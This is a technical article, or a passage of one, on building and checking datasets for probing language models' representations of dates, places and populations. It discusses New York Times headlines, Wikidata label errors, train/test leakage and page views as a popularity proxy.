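A better list could start from *A Brief History of Human Time*, in which Morgane Laouenan and colleagues combined Wikidata with several Wikipedia editions to produce a table of 2.2 million notable people. They checked 5,000 entries by hand and found that error rates depended on the source and on how notable the person was. They therefore advise against using their full list of 4.7 million names and recommend using people who appear in at least two sources. About 700,000 of the 2.2 million come from outside the English Wikipedia.

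For a probing dataset, the extra million people are less useful than the cross-checked dates. A table of any size still needs a quota or some other limit on recent centuries, and a rule for choosing people within each decade. Site links are the obvious rule to try first, given their results in the news test, with page views and counts in the training text as alternatives. The change would be easy to evaluate because the released file identifies each person by QID. A researcher could look up the site links for everyone in the Age dataset, select the 350 people per decade with the most, and count how many of the original choices remain. If most remain, the Chilean presidents are an isolated oddity, but if half disappear, the 2023 scores come from a rather different group of people from "the most famous".

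## New York Times headlines and their publication dates

The headlines dataset contains 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, each labeled with its publication date. Unlike the names in the other five datasets, a headline is usually a whole sentence, written for one day's paper. Headlines have no Wikipedia pages, so page views can't be used to measure how well known they are. The model may also never have read a given headline. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dated Data* that open training datasets contain *Times* articles only where a general web crawl picked them up.

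The probe can still succeed if the model's training text did not include the article, as long as the model has information about the event. For example, a model whose training text covered the pandemic could date the headline about socially distanced pilgrims in Mecca to 2020.

### Choosing headlines that describe events

Gurnee and Tegmark started from a public scrape of thirty years of headlines, which Jack Bandy posted on the data-sharing site Kaggle in 2021. They wanted headlines about events with a definite date, so they applied three filters to the headlines from 2010 to 2020. The headlines in the last column are invented.

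| Filter | What it mainly removes | A headline that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| First ten pages of the print edition | Features and minor items further back | "Rural Hospitals Struggle to Find Doctors" |
| Foreign, National, Politics, Washington and Obituaries desks only | Sport, arts, food and opinion | "In a Sicilian Village, a Baker Carries On" |
| No question marks | Speculation, such as "Can Congress Agree on a Budget?" | "What to Know About the Debt Limit" |

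Obituaries usually appear soon after a death, so most suit the dataset. But in March 2018 the *Times* began a series of obituaries for people who had not received one in the paper when they died, such as the journalist Ida B. Wells, who died in 1931. None of the three filters can identify obituaries for people who died long ago.

The page filter also depends on how the data records pages. Liblab, a software company, describes the *Times* archive as having separate fields for the page number and the section letter. A filter that used only the number would keep a Washington story from page 3 of the business section.

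The choice of desks excludes some events that are easy to date. A World Cup final has a more exact date than most political news, but its headline comes from the sports desk. *Time-R1* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to date news using more than 200,000 *Times* articles from 2016 to early 2025, drawn from a broader set of fifteen desks that includes business, science and opinion. The training data includes each article's abstract as well as its headline. The headline "How to Build a Better Child Care System" could come from any year, but the abstract mentions the coronavirus, which points to 2020 or later.

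### Publication date and event date

A newspaper usually reports an event the next day, and the publication date itself can vary by a day. According to History News Network's *NYT has just made historians' work harder*, the *Times* dates online articles by the day it posts them, which is usually the day before they appear in print.

A one-day difference, like a small error in a release date, has almost no effect on the score. If the headlines are spread evenly over the eleven years, their dates have a standard deviation of 11/√12, or about 3.2 years. Language models are also unlikely to have dates this exact. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a model that recalled which song had reached number one on the Billboard chart in July 2023 but got the chart date wrong.

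Articles about the past are a bigger problem. One example from Liu and colleagues is "How Russian Spies Hid Behind Bitcoin in Hacking Campaign", which appeared in July 2018 but concerns the 2016 presidential campaign. A probe that recovered the campaign's date would be about two years off, although the model had the right information about the event.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese language model with a training cutoff of 1840, shows how to separate the date of events from the date of writing. It tests the model on histories that scholars compiled after 1840 but that narrate events from before and after that year. It measures how well the model predicts the passage about each year, relative to a modern model. Because all the passages date from after the cutoff, a change in relative performance around 1840 points to the date of the events rather than the date of writing.

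A headline dataset could similarly include a second date column for when the reported event happened. For articles about past events, the researcher could then check whether the probe's predictions are closer to the event date or the publication date.

### The scores of 2023 and the added full stop

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark obtained the following R² values. The typical errors assume a standard deviation of 3.2 years.

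| Llama-2 model | Linear probe | Typical error, linear | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.564 | 2.1 years | 0.467 |
| 13 billion | 0.645 | 1.9 years | 0.656 |
| 70 billion | 0.746 | 1.6 years | 0.739 |

The linear scores for headlines rise more with model size than those for artworks or historical figures. For the smallest model, the nonlinear probe scores 0.10 lower than the linear one, the largest such gap in any of the six datasets. Memorisation may be the cause, as with the New York places.

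These probes need one activation for a whole sentence, and the last word is a somewhat arbitrary place to take it. An obituary headline, for example, often ends with the person's age, which gives little information about when they died. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore tried adding a full stop to each headline and probing the activation there. This was the only change to the input that notably improved the scores. They suggest that the models store some summary information about a sentence at its full stop.

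Their explanation is plausible. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a full stop is the earliest position at which information about a complete sentence is available. But the last word of a headline can also draw on all the other words, and the added full stop contributes no new facts. The full stop may help simply because it is the same token in every headline. The activation at "Hajj" contains a lot of information about the word itself, which the probe has to separate from information about the date. At a full stop, the part of the activation that comes from the token itself is the same for every headline.

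Adding another fixed token, such as a comma, would help distinguish these explanations. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that commas and articles also carry a surprising amount of context, and that removing them lowers models' scores on question-answering tests, so the benefit may not be specific to full stops.

It may also depend on the model. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 could still answer questions when the researchers zeroed almost all activations in its later layers, as long as they kept those at full stops and question marks. This worked only in the first and last layers of a DeepSeek model, and only in three of the middle and later layers of a Gemma model. Anyone reusing the headlines with a new model should test both positions and choose between them using only training rows.

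### Five headlines about one fire

Gurnee and Tegmark do not describe a grouped split for headlines, so headlines about the same event can fall in both the training and test sets. The dataset has about 50 headlines a week, so a major story could easily account for several of them.

Suppose it contains these invented headlines from the week after the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris on 15 April 2019:

| Publication date | Headline | Side of the split |
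|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Fire Tears Through Notre-Dame as Paris Watches | Training |
| 17 April | Donors Pledge Millions to Rebuild Notre-Dame | Training |
| 18 April | Investigators Question Workers at Notre-Dame | Test |
| 20 April | Engineers Race to Secure Notre-Dame's Walls | Training |
| 21 April | Paris Marks Easter Without Notre-Dame | Training |

The average date of the four training headlines is 18 April or slightly later. A probe that associates "Notre-Dame" with that date will get the test headline almost exactly right, even if the model has no information about when the fire happened. As with buildings in a complex, when one headline from a group of five is in the test set, a random split would almost always put at least one of the others in the training set.

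If a third of the test headlines belonged to such stories and the probe dated them perfectly, an R² of only about 0.35 on the rest would match the smallest model's 0.564. The actual effect is probably much smaller, since leaving out a whole year raised the largest model's proximity error only from 0.182 to 0.200.

### Grouping by event or splitting by time

One remedy is to keep all the headlines about an event on the same side of the split. *News Headline Grouping as a Challenging NLU Task* (2021) gives instructions for grouping headlines by event by hand. Annotators read headlines in date order and give each one either a new number or the number of an earlier headline about the same event. They treat headlines several months apart as being about different events, even if the wording is nearly the same, and put vague headlines in groups of their own.

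These groups may be too narrow to prevent leakage. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023), which reuses the data to test automatic grouping, defines an event as "an action that occurred at a specific time and place". By that definition, the fire and the donors' pledges are separate events, so a split could still divide them. The data also sorts 1,679 articles into ten broader, long-running stories, and splitting by story would keep the two together.

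Grouping 28,389 headlines by hand would take a lot of work. A simple program could link headlines that share a rare word and appeared within two weeks of each other, then put linked headlines in the same group. It would have to ignore common words such as "Senate", which could link most of the dataset into a single group.

The other remedy is to split the headlines by time and leave a gap between the training and test sets. In each year, the researcher could test on one month, discard the two months on each side, and train on the remaining seven. This discards a third of the headlines, but repeating it with each month as the test month would test all of them. Training on the early years and testing on the late ones would be simpler, but the probe would have to predict dates outside the range of its training labels.

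The gap has to be longer than a typical story stays in the news. If the *Times* was still writing about Notre-Dame in May, a probe trained on those headlines would date the April ones only about a month too late. That error is tiny compared with the 3.2-year standard deviation, so a one-week gap would help very little.

Confidence intervals should also account for related headlines, for example by resampling whole stories or weeks. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) resample whole years when they test what models remember about economic growth, because good and bad quarters cluster in time.

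### Presidents' names as clues

Neither remedy removes clues that last for years, most obviously the names of people in office. Barack Obama was president until 20 January 2017 and Donald Trump for the rest of the period, so a predictor given only which of them was in office could output "mid-2013" for Obama and "early 2019" for Trump. If the headlines were spread evenly over the period, its R² would be 0.69, higher than those of the two smaller Llama-2 models.

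Many headlines don't indicate who was president, and Trump's name was already common during the campaign. If half of the headlines identified the president and the predictor guessed the overall average date for the rest, R² would be about 0.35. Other officeholders' names also help date headlines. For example, David Cameron was Britain's prime minister until July 2016, and Pope Benedict XVI resigned in February 2013. Given these clues, Garg's high spelling floor of 0.45 for the headlines is unsurprising.

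Knowing when someone held office is knowledge about time, but a probe can date headlines that mention "Trump" even if the model lacks that knowledge. As with "LaGuardia", the model only has to preserve the name, and the probe can learn its date from the training labels. Subtracting each presidency's average date would show whether the probe can order headlines within a presidency. It would also help to score headlines that name no officeholder separately.

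### Headlines from after a model's training cutoff

Llama-2's training text extends beyond 2020, so its training cutoff, the date at which that text ends, matters little here. The cutoff does matter for Pythia, as it did for the deaths of 2021. Cheng and colleagues measured how well models predict 500 *Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. The predictions of Pythia and related models got worse in early 2020, when the web crawls in their training data end. Many of the dataset's 2020 headlines, including the one about the pilgrims, are therefore too recent for Pythia.

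Cutoff dates are often uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for statements and minutes from the committee that sets American interest rates. The most recent was from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Estimates based on how well a model predicts text can have even larger errors. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), estimates from dated versions of Wikipedia articles missed the cutoffs of 13 models by an average of 2.7 years. Dataset builders should therefore leave a margin around the stated date.

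Newer news datasets split training and test articles at a cutoff date. Liu and colleagues trained on real articles up to July 2024 and tested on articles from August 2024 to February 2025. They had another model write synthetic articles so that training could cover the test months without using real news from them.

Because the test period is so short, a constant guess can score well under their scoring rule. An answer that is off by Δ months earns e^(−0.1Δ) points, plus up to 0.1 for correct formatting. If the articles are spread evenly over the seven months, always answering "November 2024" earns about 0.85, or 0.95 with the formatting bonus, while their best model scored 0.78. The same constant guess would have an R² of zero at best.

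A model may have information about an event even when an article about it is excluded from training, because other articles may cover the same news. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) addresses this by adding test questions drawn only from pages published after its most recent training data.

Headlines from after the model's cutoff can also serve as a control, because a probe can date them only from clues such as names and style. Even a date alone can help a model do better than guessing. Arunkumar and colleagues asked a model with a 2011 cutoff whether American economic growth was above 2% in given quarters from 2012 to 2024, and it had an AUROC of 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. If the headlines cover only a short period after the cutoff, errors in months are a better comparison than R², which depends on the spread of the dates.

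### Sources for older periods

For earlier news, a dataset builder could use *Newswire*, an archive that Silcock, Arora and colleagues assembled from American newspapers. It has 2.7 million articles from 1878 to 1977 that news agencies sent to local papers. The articles are georeferenced, so they could supply labels for both time and place. However, the places are unevenly distributed, and 27% of the content comes from Washington.

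Newspapers reproduced each article 32 times on average. The archive combines these copies into one record, but someone working from the original newspapers would have to combine them before splitting the data into training and test sets, or almost every test article would have a copy in training. The number of copies could also serve as a popularity proxy, which the *Times* headlines lack.

A list of dated events avoids the difference between publication date and event date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained on historical text. If a model answers correctly about an event after its cutoff, this suggests that later text leaked into its training data. A wrong answer is evidence against leakage only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff. A modern language model helped to select the events, so the list favours those it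 could already recall.

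## Birth years, death years and populations taken from Wikidata

Wikidata is the most convenient source of labels for people and towns. It stores date of birth as property P569, date of death as P570 and population as P1082. However, Wikidata is a general database, and nobody checked that each value makes sense as the answer to a question about a name.

### Six properties, a thousand entities each

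Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, took six of the most frequent numeric properties from an April 2022 copy of Wikidata. For each property, they drew 1,000 random entities from the most popular 10%, measuring popularity by links in Wikidata and the length of the Wikipedia article. They held out another 100 for interventions.

They put each name into a question, such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?", and saved the activation at the name's last token, about 30% of the way through the layers. Their probe was a partial least squares regression. It compresses each activation to a few numbers, called components, that vary as closely as possible with the label, and predicts the label from them.

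The probe's labels were the model's own answers rather than Wikidata's values. If a model gave 1912 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, the label would be 1912. The table gives the best R² for each property.

| Label | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Birth year | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death year | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
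| Latitude | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Longitude | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Population | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Elevation | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Two to six components were enough to reach 95% of each score. Birth year had the highest R² in every model, and elevation had by far the lowest.

These scores show that the activation predicts the model's answers, but they don't show that the model has correct information. If a model based its answers about birth years on how old-fashioned a name sounds, the probe could predict those answers very well even though the model had no information about the people.

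Heinzerling and Inui also tested whether the components affect the model's answers by pushing the activations around a name along a single component and asking the question again. In Llama-2 13B, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.65 for population. Pushing along one component moved the model's answer for Popper's birth year from 1902 to as early as 1880 and as late as 2012. The population it gave for the German town of Zittau rose to 7.5 billion.

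The components are not very specific. Pushing along the birth-year components also shifted the stated death years, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, because people born later usually die later, but the researchers suggest that some components may represent small and large numbers in general.

### Spock's death and the population of "Lebanese"

Random samples of the rows show how noisy the data is. The ten entities in the death-year sample include Spock, the *Star Trek* character, with a death year of 2263. Wikidata uses the same property for the deaths of fictional characters and real people. The ten entities in the population sample include "Lebanese", with a value of 8,000,000, which led to the question "What is the population of Lebanese?"

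One bad row in ten is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. But even a few bad rows can have a large effect because their values are often extreme. If the ten death years were used as labels, Spock alone would account for 41% of their variance, and "Lebanese" would account for 73% of the variance of the ten populations.

Using the logarithm of the population reduces the second figure to 31%. It also makes the errors more meaningful, because a village and a country then have the same error when the prediction is ten times too high, rather than when it is off by 100,000 people.

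In other rows, the value is fine but the name is ambiguous. "Albert" refers to a French town with 9,930 people. "Cambridge" refers to the city in Massachusetts and has a longitude of −71.11, so a model's answer would differ from the label by 71 degrees if it gave the longitude of the English city.

Wikidata often has several values for one property, and Heinzerling and Inui chose the most common one. This works when several sources agree on a birth date. But a growing city may have a different population for each census, so every value occurs once and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. A program that breaks ties by taking the smallest value would pick the oldest census. It is better to choose the population by its date, which Wikidata usually records.

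Using the model's own answers as labels protected the R² scores from most of these problems. If a model interprets "Cambridge" as the English city, its activation and its answer should both reflect that reading. Reusing the rows with Wikidata's values as labels would remove this protection.

### Birth years and populations in Llama-3

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, studied whether models represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. For one experiment, they took about 1,000 birth years of celebrities and populations of cities and countries from Wikidata. They asked two Llama-3 models for each number, discarded wrong answers, and fitted partial least squares probes to the activations at the question mark. These are the rank correlations:

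| Model | Birth year | Population |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.03 | 0.62 |

The probe recovers birth years better than populations in the larger model, as it does in all four older models. It recovers almost nothing about the order of birth years in the smaller model. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute this to disorder among the earlier birth years. The smaller model probably also answered fewer questions correctly, which would leave fewer rows and make the result less certain. The paper doesn't describe a held-out test set, so the correlations may be somewhat too high.

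They attribute the weaker population results to border changes, inconsistent reports and rounding, which make the figures in text vary. A birth year doesn't change, but a model's training text may give several populations for the same city, all correct when published.

Discarding rows where the model's answer doesn't match Wikidata removes most of Wikidata's errors, because an incorrect row is kept only if the model makes the same error. But it also restricts the test to facts the model can recall, and it can remove correct rows. If the label is a city's population in 2020 and the model gives the correct figure for 2010, a strict filter discards the row. Accepting population figures within, say, 20% of the label would reduce this problem.

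### An audit of questions from Wikidata

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) examines the errors more systematically. It estimates a language model's size from how many obscure facts the model recalls, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata, and many ask when an institution was founded. Li checked the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers against Wikipedia and other sources, and sorted the problems into five categories.

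| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Wikidata has a wrong or outdated value | Makran Medical College has a founding year of 2015, but Wikipedia gives 2017 |
| The query fetched the wrong field | The George Eastman Museum had the year 1905, when its building went up; Wikidata's founding year is 1947 |
| The name fits several things | "Madonna and Child", "Stone Bridge", "Putnam" |
| The fact is in dispute | Loaita Cay appears under Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it |
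| Several answers are correct | The Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders |

Li counts repairs rather than errors in each category. The audit led to 119 changes: 4 corrected answers, 64 questions rewritten to identify the entity, and 51 replacements. Li gives the number of audited questions as 557, but the paper's breakdown lists only 341 Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers. The changes affected 21% or 35% of the audited questions, depending on which count is right. Some replacements were also meant to add variety, so the true error rate is probably lower.

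Ambiguous names were the most common problem and affected about 12% of the questions. A simple calculation shows what such a rate could do to a probe. Suppose a share q of the test labels belongs to other entities, as if someone had drawn those labels at random from the same distribution. The squared difference between two random draws averages twice the variance, so a probe that predicted every true value perfectly would score

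R² = 1 − 2q

With q at 12%, a perfect probe would score only 0.76. Many real errors are smaller than those a random draw would produce. For example, the founding year of the medical college was off by only two years.

A dataset builder can introduce an error even when Wikidata is right, as with the George Eastman Museum. A museum can have separate years for its founding, its opening and the construction of its building, and the query has to select the right one. Founding years passed about 95% of the checks, and most failures came from queries that selected the wrong date.

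Other properties did much worse. Founders of organisations passed 75% of the checks. Company headquarters passed only 25%, mostly because companies had moved. These percentages are rough, since they come from about 120 checks across ten kinds of fact, but they suggest that fixed facts are safer labels than ones that change. The audit did not cover populations, but they change too, so they probably need more care than death dates.

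Li clarified ambiguous names by adding a detail from a different field, as in "the town of Putnam in Connecticut". This works well when the label is a founding year. When the label is a location, naming the state reveals most of the answer, as it did for "Iowa's Dallas County", so dropping the ambiguous name is usually better.

Even after the audit, an automated check found 29 Wikidata questions whose names matched at least two items of the same type. It also flagged 59 questions about researchers who share a name with someone else, and one answer already known to be wrong. Dropping all 89 questions raised the R² between the models' sizes and their scores only from 0.900 to 0.910. Each model's score is an average over hundreds of questions, which may be why the R² changed so little.

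### Vital Persons

Starting from a list that people have already checked avoids many of these problems. Wikipedia's editors maintain lists of "vital articles", the subjects they consider most important for an encyclopedia. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) took 1,929 people from one of these lists and looked up their births and deaths in Wikidata. They used the dataset, Vital Persons, to train models to give less exact answers when unsure, such as a year instead of a day.

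The dataset keeps each date at the precision recorded in Wikidata, which may be an exact day for a modern scientist's birth but only a century for an ancient poet's. If Wikidata has only the year, a model that answers with a day gets no credit, because nobody can check the extra detail against the label. The dataset excludes people with a date less precise than a century.

Each person also needed a birth or death with both a date and a place that the researchers could trace to a city. This left 1,640 people.

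| Field | People with a value | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Birth date | 1,639 | 99.9% |
| Death date | 1,539 | 93.8% |
| Birthplace | 1,264 | 77.1% |
| Place of death | 1,280 | 78.0% |

A birthplace in Wikidata may be a hospital or a neighbourhood, so Ellinger and Groh followed its links upwards to a city, country and continent. They used each item's type to distinguish cities from districts. An AI model then flagged suspicious labels, which they reviewed by hand. They corrected 17 of the 2,544 locations, or 0.7%, mostly because a district or metropolitan area was listed instead of a city. The true error rate may be higher, since they reviewed only the flagged labels.

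Each person can have up to four closely related labels, so the researchers used a grouped split that keeps each person's labels on the same side.

A dataset of dates alone does not need to require a place for each person. The filters removed 289 people. Ancient figures are the most likely to lack a known birthplace or an exact date, so a builder who wants to cover three thousand years would lose some of the people who are hardest to replace.

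The study also shows the danger of using a model's own answers as labels. Ellinger and Groh asked Gemma 4 31B twenty times when the chemist Harold Urey was born, and it answered 1898 every time, but he was born in 1893. If the model's answer were the label, a probe that predicted 1898 would be scored as correct.

### Cleaning one property, step by step

Suppose a builder wants death years for a new dataset. This query to Wikidata handles the first few checks:

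```
SELECT ?person ?name ?date ?precision ?calendar
WHERE {
  ?person wdt:P31 wd:Q5 ;
          rdfs:label ?name ;
          p:P570 ?statement .
  ?statement a wikibase:BestRank ;
             psv:P570 ?value .
  ?value wikibase:timeValue ?date ;
         wikibase:timePrecision ?precision ;
         wikibase:timeCalendarModel ?calendar .
  FILTER (lang(?name) = "en" && ?precision >= 9)
}
```

Running the query for everyone at once would probably exceed the time limit of Wikidata's public query service. One of the ten rounds of queries in Li's audit returned nothing for this reason. The builder can query a few hundred people at a time or, like Heinzerling and Inui, work from a downloaded copy of Wikidata.

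The condition on P31, the property for an item's type, keeps only humans (Q5), which removes Spock. For populations, the builder would select settlements instead, which would remove "Lebanese". The query would also have to include subclasses (P279), because Wikidata may classify a French town as a "commune of France".

**Rank.** Editors can mark a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. A deprecated statement often records a claim that editors know to be wrong. The BestRank condition selects preferred statements, or normal ones if none is preferred. Without it, the query would also return deprecated dates. Some people will still have several dates. The builder can take the middle of the range if the dates differ by only a few years, and drop the person otherwise.

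Wikidata stores a full date even when only the century is known, with a code for its precision: 11 for a day, 10 for a month, 9 for a year, 8 for a decade and 7 for a century. A death in the twelfth century might appear as 1 January 1200. A query that ignores the code would treat 1200 as the exact year, and the label could be wrong by almost a century. Requiring a precision of at least 9 removes such dates, along with many people from antiquity. To keep those people, the builder can use the middle of the century as the label and score them separately. If deaths are spread evenly over the century, the typical error of the label is 100/√12, or about 29 years.

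A person's death year can depend on the calendar. Isaac Newton died on 20 March 1726 by the English calendar then in use, in which the new year began on 25 March, and on 31 March 1727 by the modern calendar. A one-year difference hardly affects R² in a dataset that covers centuries. It matters more if the builder discards answers that don't exactly match the label, because a model that answers 1726 is repeating the year given in many older sources.

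**Years BC.** There is no year 0 between 1 BC and AD 1, but some data formats include one. Julius Caesar died in 44 BC, which can appear as −44 or −43 depending on the format, so it helps to check one familiar person before converting the rest. Losing the minus sign causes a much larger error. Aristotle died in 322 BC, and his label would be 643 years too late.

The query misses some shared names because it returns only people with a death date. It finds the actor Steve McQueen, who died in 1980, but not the film director Steve McQueen, who has no death date. The builder therefore needs to search for each name among all the people in Wikidata, including their alternative names. "Richard Burton", for example, could be the actor who died in 1984 or the explorer Richard Francis Burton, who died in 1890. The simplest rule is to drop shared names. Keeping the person who is much better known preserves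 more rows but requires a measure of popularity.

Finally, the builder should draw 100 of the remaining rows at random and check them by hand against another source. If all 100 are correct, the true error rate is probably below 3%. A perfect probe's R² would then fall by at most about 0.06, even if every remaining error were as bad as a random label.

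## How well page views measure what a model has read

Correct labels are of little use for entities that a model has hardly read about. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore dropped places with fewer than 5,000 Wikipedia page views, and many other researchers filter or sort entities in the same way. This only works if the training text often mentions the things that people look up on Wikipedia. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this assumption and found matches between page views and mentions in training text that ranged from close to weak.

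### PopQA and the habit of counting views

The practice of using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity comes mainly from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Alex Mallen and colleagues published in 2023. The questions concern subjects of very different popularity, and language models answered more accurately when the subject had more views. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) credit PopQA with establishing page views as a standard popularity proxy. They add that page views are practical because anyone can look them up and they don't depend on one model's training data.

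The alternative is to count mentions in the training text itself, but most developers don't publish it.

### Passages that name both the subject and the answer

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, avoided this problem by training twelve models of their own, with up to a billion parameters, only on English Wikipedia. They also marked where the text mentions each of more than seven million entities.

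A plain search for names would have been much easier but much less accurate. "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal, and an article about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". Gottesman and colleagues combined Wikipedia's own hyperlinks with two programs, one that matches names to Wikidata items and one that works out what words like "he" and "the team" refer to. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved this way concerned the right entity, compared with as little as 27% when they searched for names and aliases and ignored capitalization.

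They then asked which of five numbers best predicts whether their largest model answers a PopQA question correctly:

- the page views of the question's subject
- the page views of the answer
- the number of passages that mention the subject
- the number that mention the answer
- the number that mention both

The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer tracked accuracy best, even for models trained on a wider range of text than Wikipedia. The model answered 7.4% of all the questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together.

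Page views can be a poor measure of how often a model has read a particular fact. Suppose a television actor's article draws two million views a year, but only three passages in the training text say where she was born. A model may well have learned a lot about her roles without learning her birthplace.

The comparison puts page views at a slight disadvantage, though. The joint count uses the correct answer, since it covers passages that mention both the subject and that answer, but the subject's page views are the same for every question about her, easy or hard. The result therefore doesn't show that page views are a poor measure of how often the text mentions the subject.

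For a probing dataset, the joint count is still more relevant. A model can learn roughly where a town is from passages that name it together with its country, its region or a nearby city, and when someone died from passages that mention the person with a date or with contemporaries. A builder who has the training text could count these passages instead of all mentions of the name.

### Names in 7.4 trillion tokens

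In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested page views against the complete training text of OLMo-3, an open model. They drew 5,000 random entities of each of five types from Wikidata. They used an AI model to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, then counted how often each entity's name and remaining aliases occur in 7.4 trillion tokens.

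For each type, they kept only the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. They compared the counts with page views from July 2015, when the statistics begin, to the end of 2024, when OLMo's training text ends. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Type | All 400 | 200 rarest | 200 most frequent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Location | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
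| Organisation | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Art | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Product | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude from the first column that name counts and page views agree strongly, but much of this agreement comes from leaving out the 4,600 entities in the middle. If page views separated the 200 rarest entities from the 200 most frequent perfectly, but ordered the entities within each group at random, the correlation over all 400 would still be 0.75, almost exactly the average of 0.76. This is because three quarters of the variance in their ranks lies between the two groups.

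Page views are good for distinguishing very obscure entities from very well-known ones, particularly for people and places, which is roughly what a low cutoff has to do. They are useless for ranking obscure people or places, so a builder can't improve a dataset by moving the cutoff among entities that hardly appear in the training text.

Among the most frequent entities, page views are a much better guide for locations (0.70) than for art (0.16). This supports filtering the world dataset by page views, but gives less support for using the same filter on the artworks. The low figure for art may be partly due to inaccurate counts, because many titles are ordinary words or phrases. For example, a search for a song called "Hello" would mostly find greetings.

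Mozafari and colleagues also asked OLMo models which of two entities is more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. For the rarest entities, the two models' rankings correlated with the name counts at 0.28 and 0.31, which is weak but clearly better than page views. The method needs a very large number of prompts. Comparing 400 entities per type took about 4.8 million, and the world dataset has 783 million possible pairs of places. The method also uses the model being tested to choose the test questions, which could favour entities that the model happens to handle well.

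### Wikipedia text and name probabilities

A second comparison found a much weaker relationship. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured an entity's popularity by the number of facts that point to it in a network of 432,562 facts. They checked this measure against page views from 2024 and against name counts in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. Over 35,868 entities, page views and name counts had a Spearman correlation of only 0.35. The number of facts correlated at 0.31 with name counts and 0.24 with page views.

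The size of the text sample probably explains part of the low figure. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so a sample of 200,000 contains about one in 35. A name that occurs 35 times in the whole encyclopedia would occur once in the sample on average. If the mentions were scattered at random, the name would be missing 37% of the time, occur once 37% of the time, and occur twice or more in the remaining 26%. This much noise in the counts limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure.

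The counting may also have missed some mentions. ESPN, the American sports network, has a count of only one in the sample of about 100 million tokens, which is surprisingly low given how many sports articles mention it.

Abdallah and colleagues compared page views with something else again, the probability that a model assigns to a name. They were studying whether models prefer famous wrong answers in multiple-choice tests, and wanted to check that page views reflect what is familiar to the models. Their measure for an entity e, whose name has L tokens, is

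Fam(e) = (1/L) Σ log P(tₗ | t₁, …, tₗ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gives to each token of the name, given the tokens before it. A higher average means the name is more predictable to the model. The Spearman correlation between this average and page views had a mean of 0.70 across 22 models. It ranged from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.85 for the largest (32 billion). The smallest Llama-2 model had a correlation of 0.68.

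A name can be very probable even when the person is unknown, as with an unknown man called John Smith. Averaging log probabilities over tokens also favours names with predictable endings. If a model gives the two tokens of a name probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, the average natural log probability is −3.8. For another name with the same two probabilities and a third token at 0.9, the average is −2.6, even if the model has read about both entities equally often.

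### Why the correlations can all be right

The three studies compared page views with different things, for different entities:

| Study | Compared page views with | Entities | Years of views | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Mozafari and colleagues | Name counts in 7.4 trillion tokens | 2,000, all very rare or very frequent | 2015–2024 | 0.76 |
| Abdallah and colleagues | Probability of the name | Answers to quiz questions | 2015–2024 | 0.70 |
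| Zhang and colleagues | Name counts in 100 million tokens | 35,868 that occur at least once | 2024 | 0.35 |

The choice of entities alone could account for a large difference. Keeping only the two extremes raises a correlation. Dropping entities with a count of zero, as Zhang and colleagues did with about 40% of theirs, tends to lower it, because it removes the easiest contrast, between entities that appear in the text and those that don't. The texts also differ in size by a factor of 74,000. A single year of page views is also more sensitive to passing events than nearly ten years of them.

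None of these correlations applies directly to the world dataset, where every place has at least 5,000 views and most are neither famous nor completely obscure. The most relevant test would be to count how often a few thousand of its places appear together with their countries in an open model's training text, and compare the counts with the page views in the released file.

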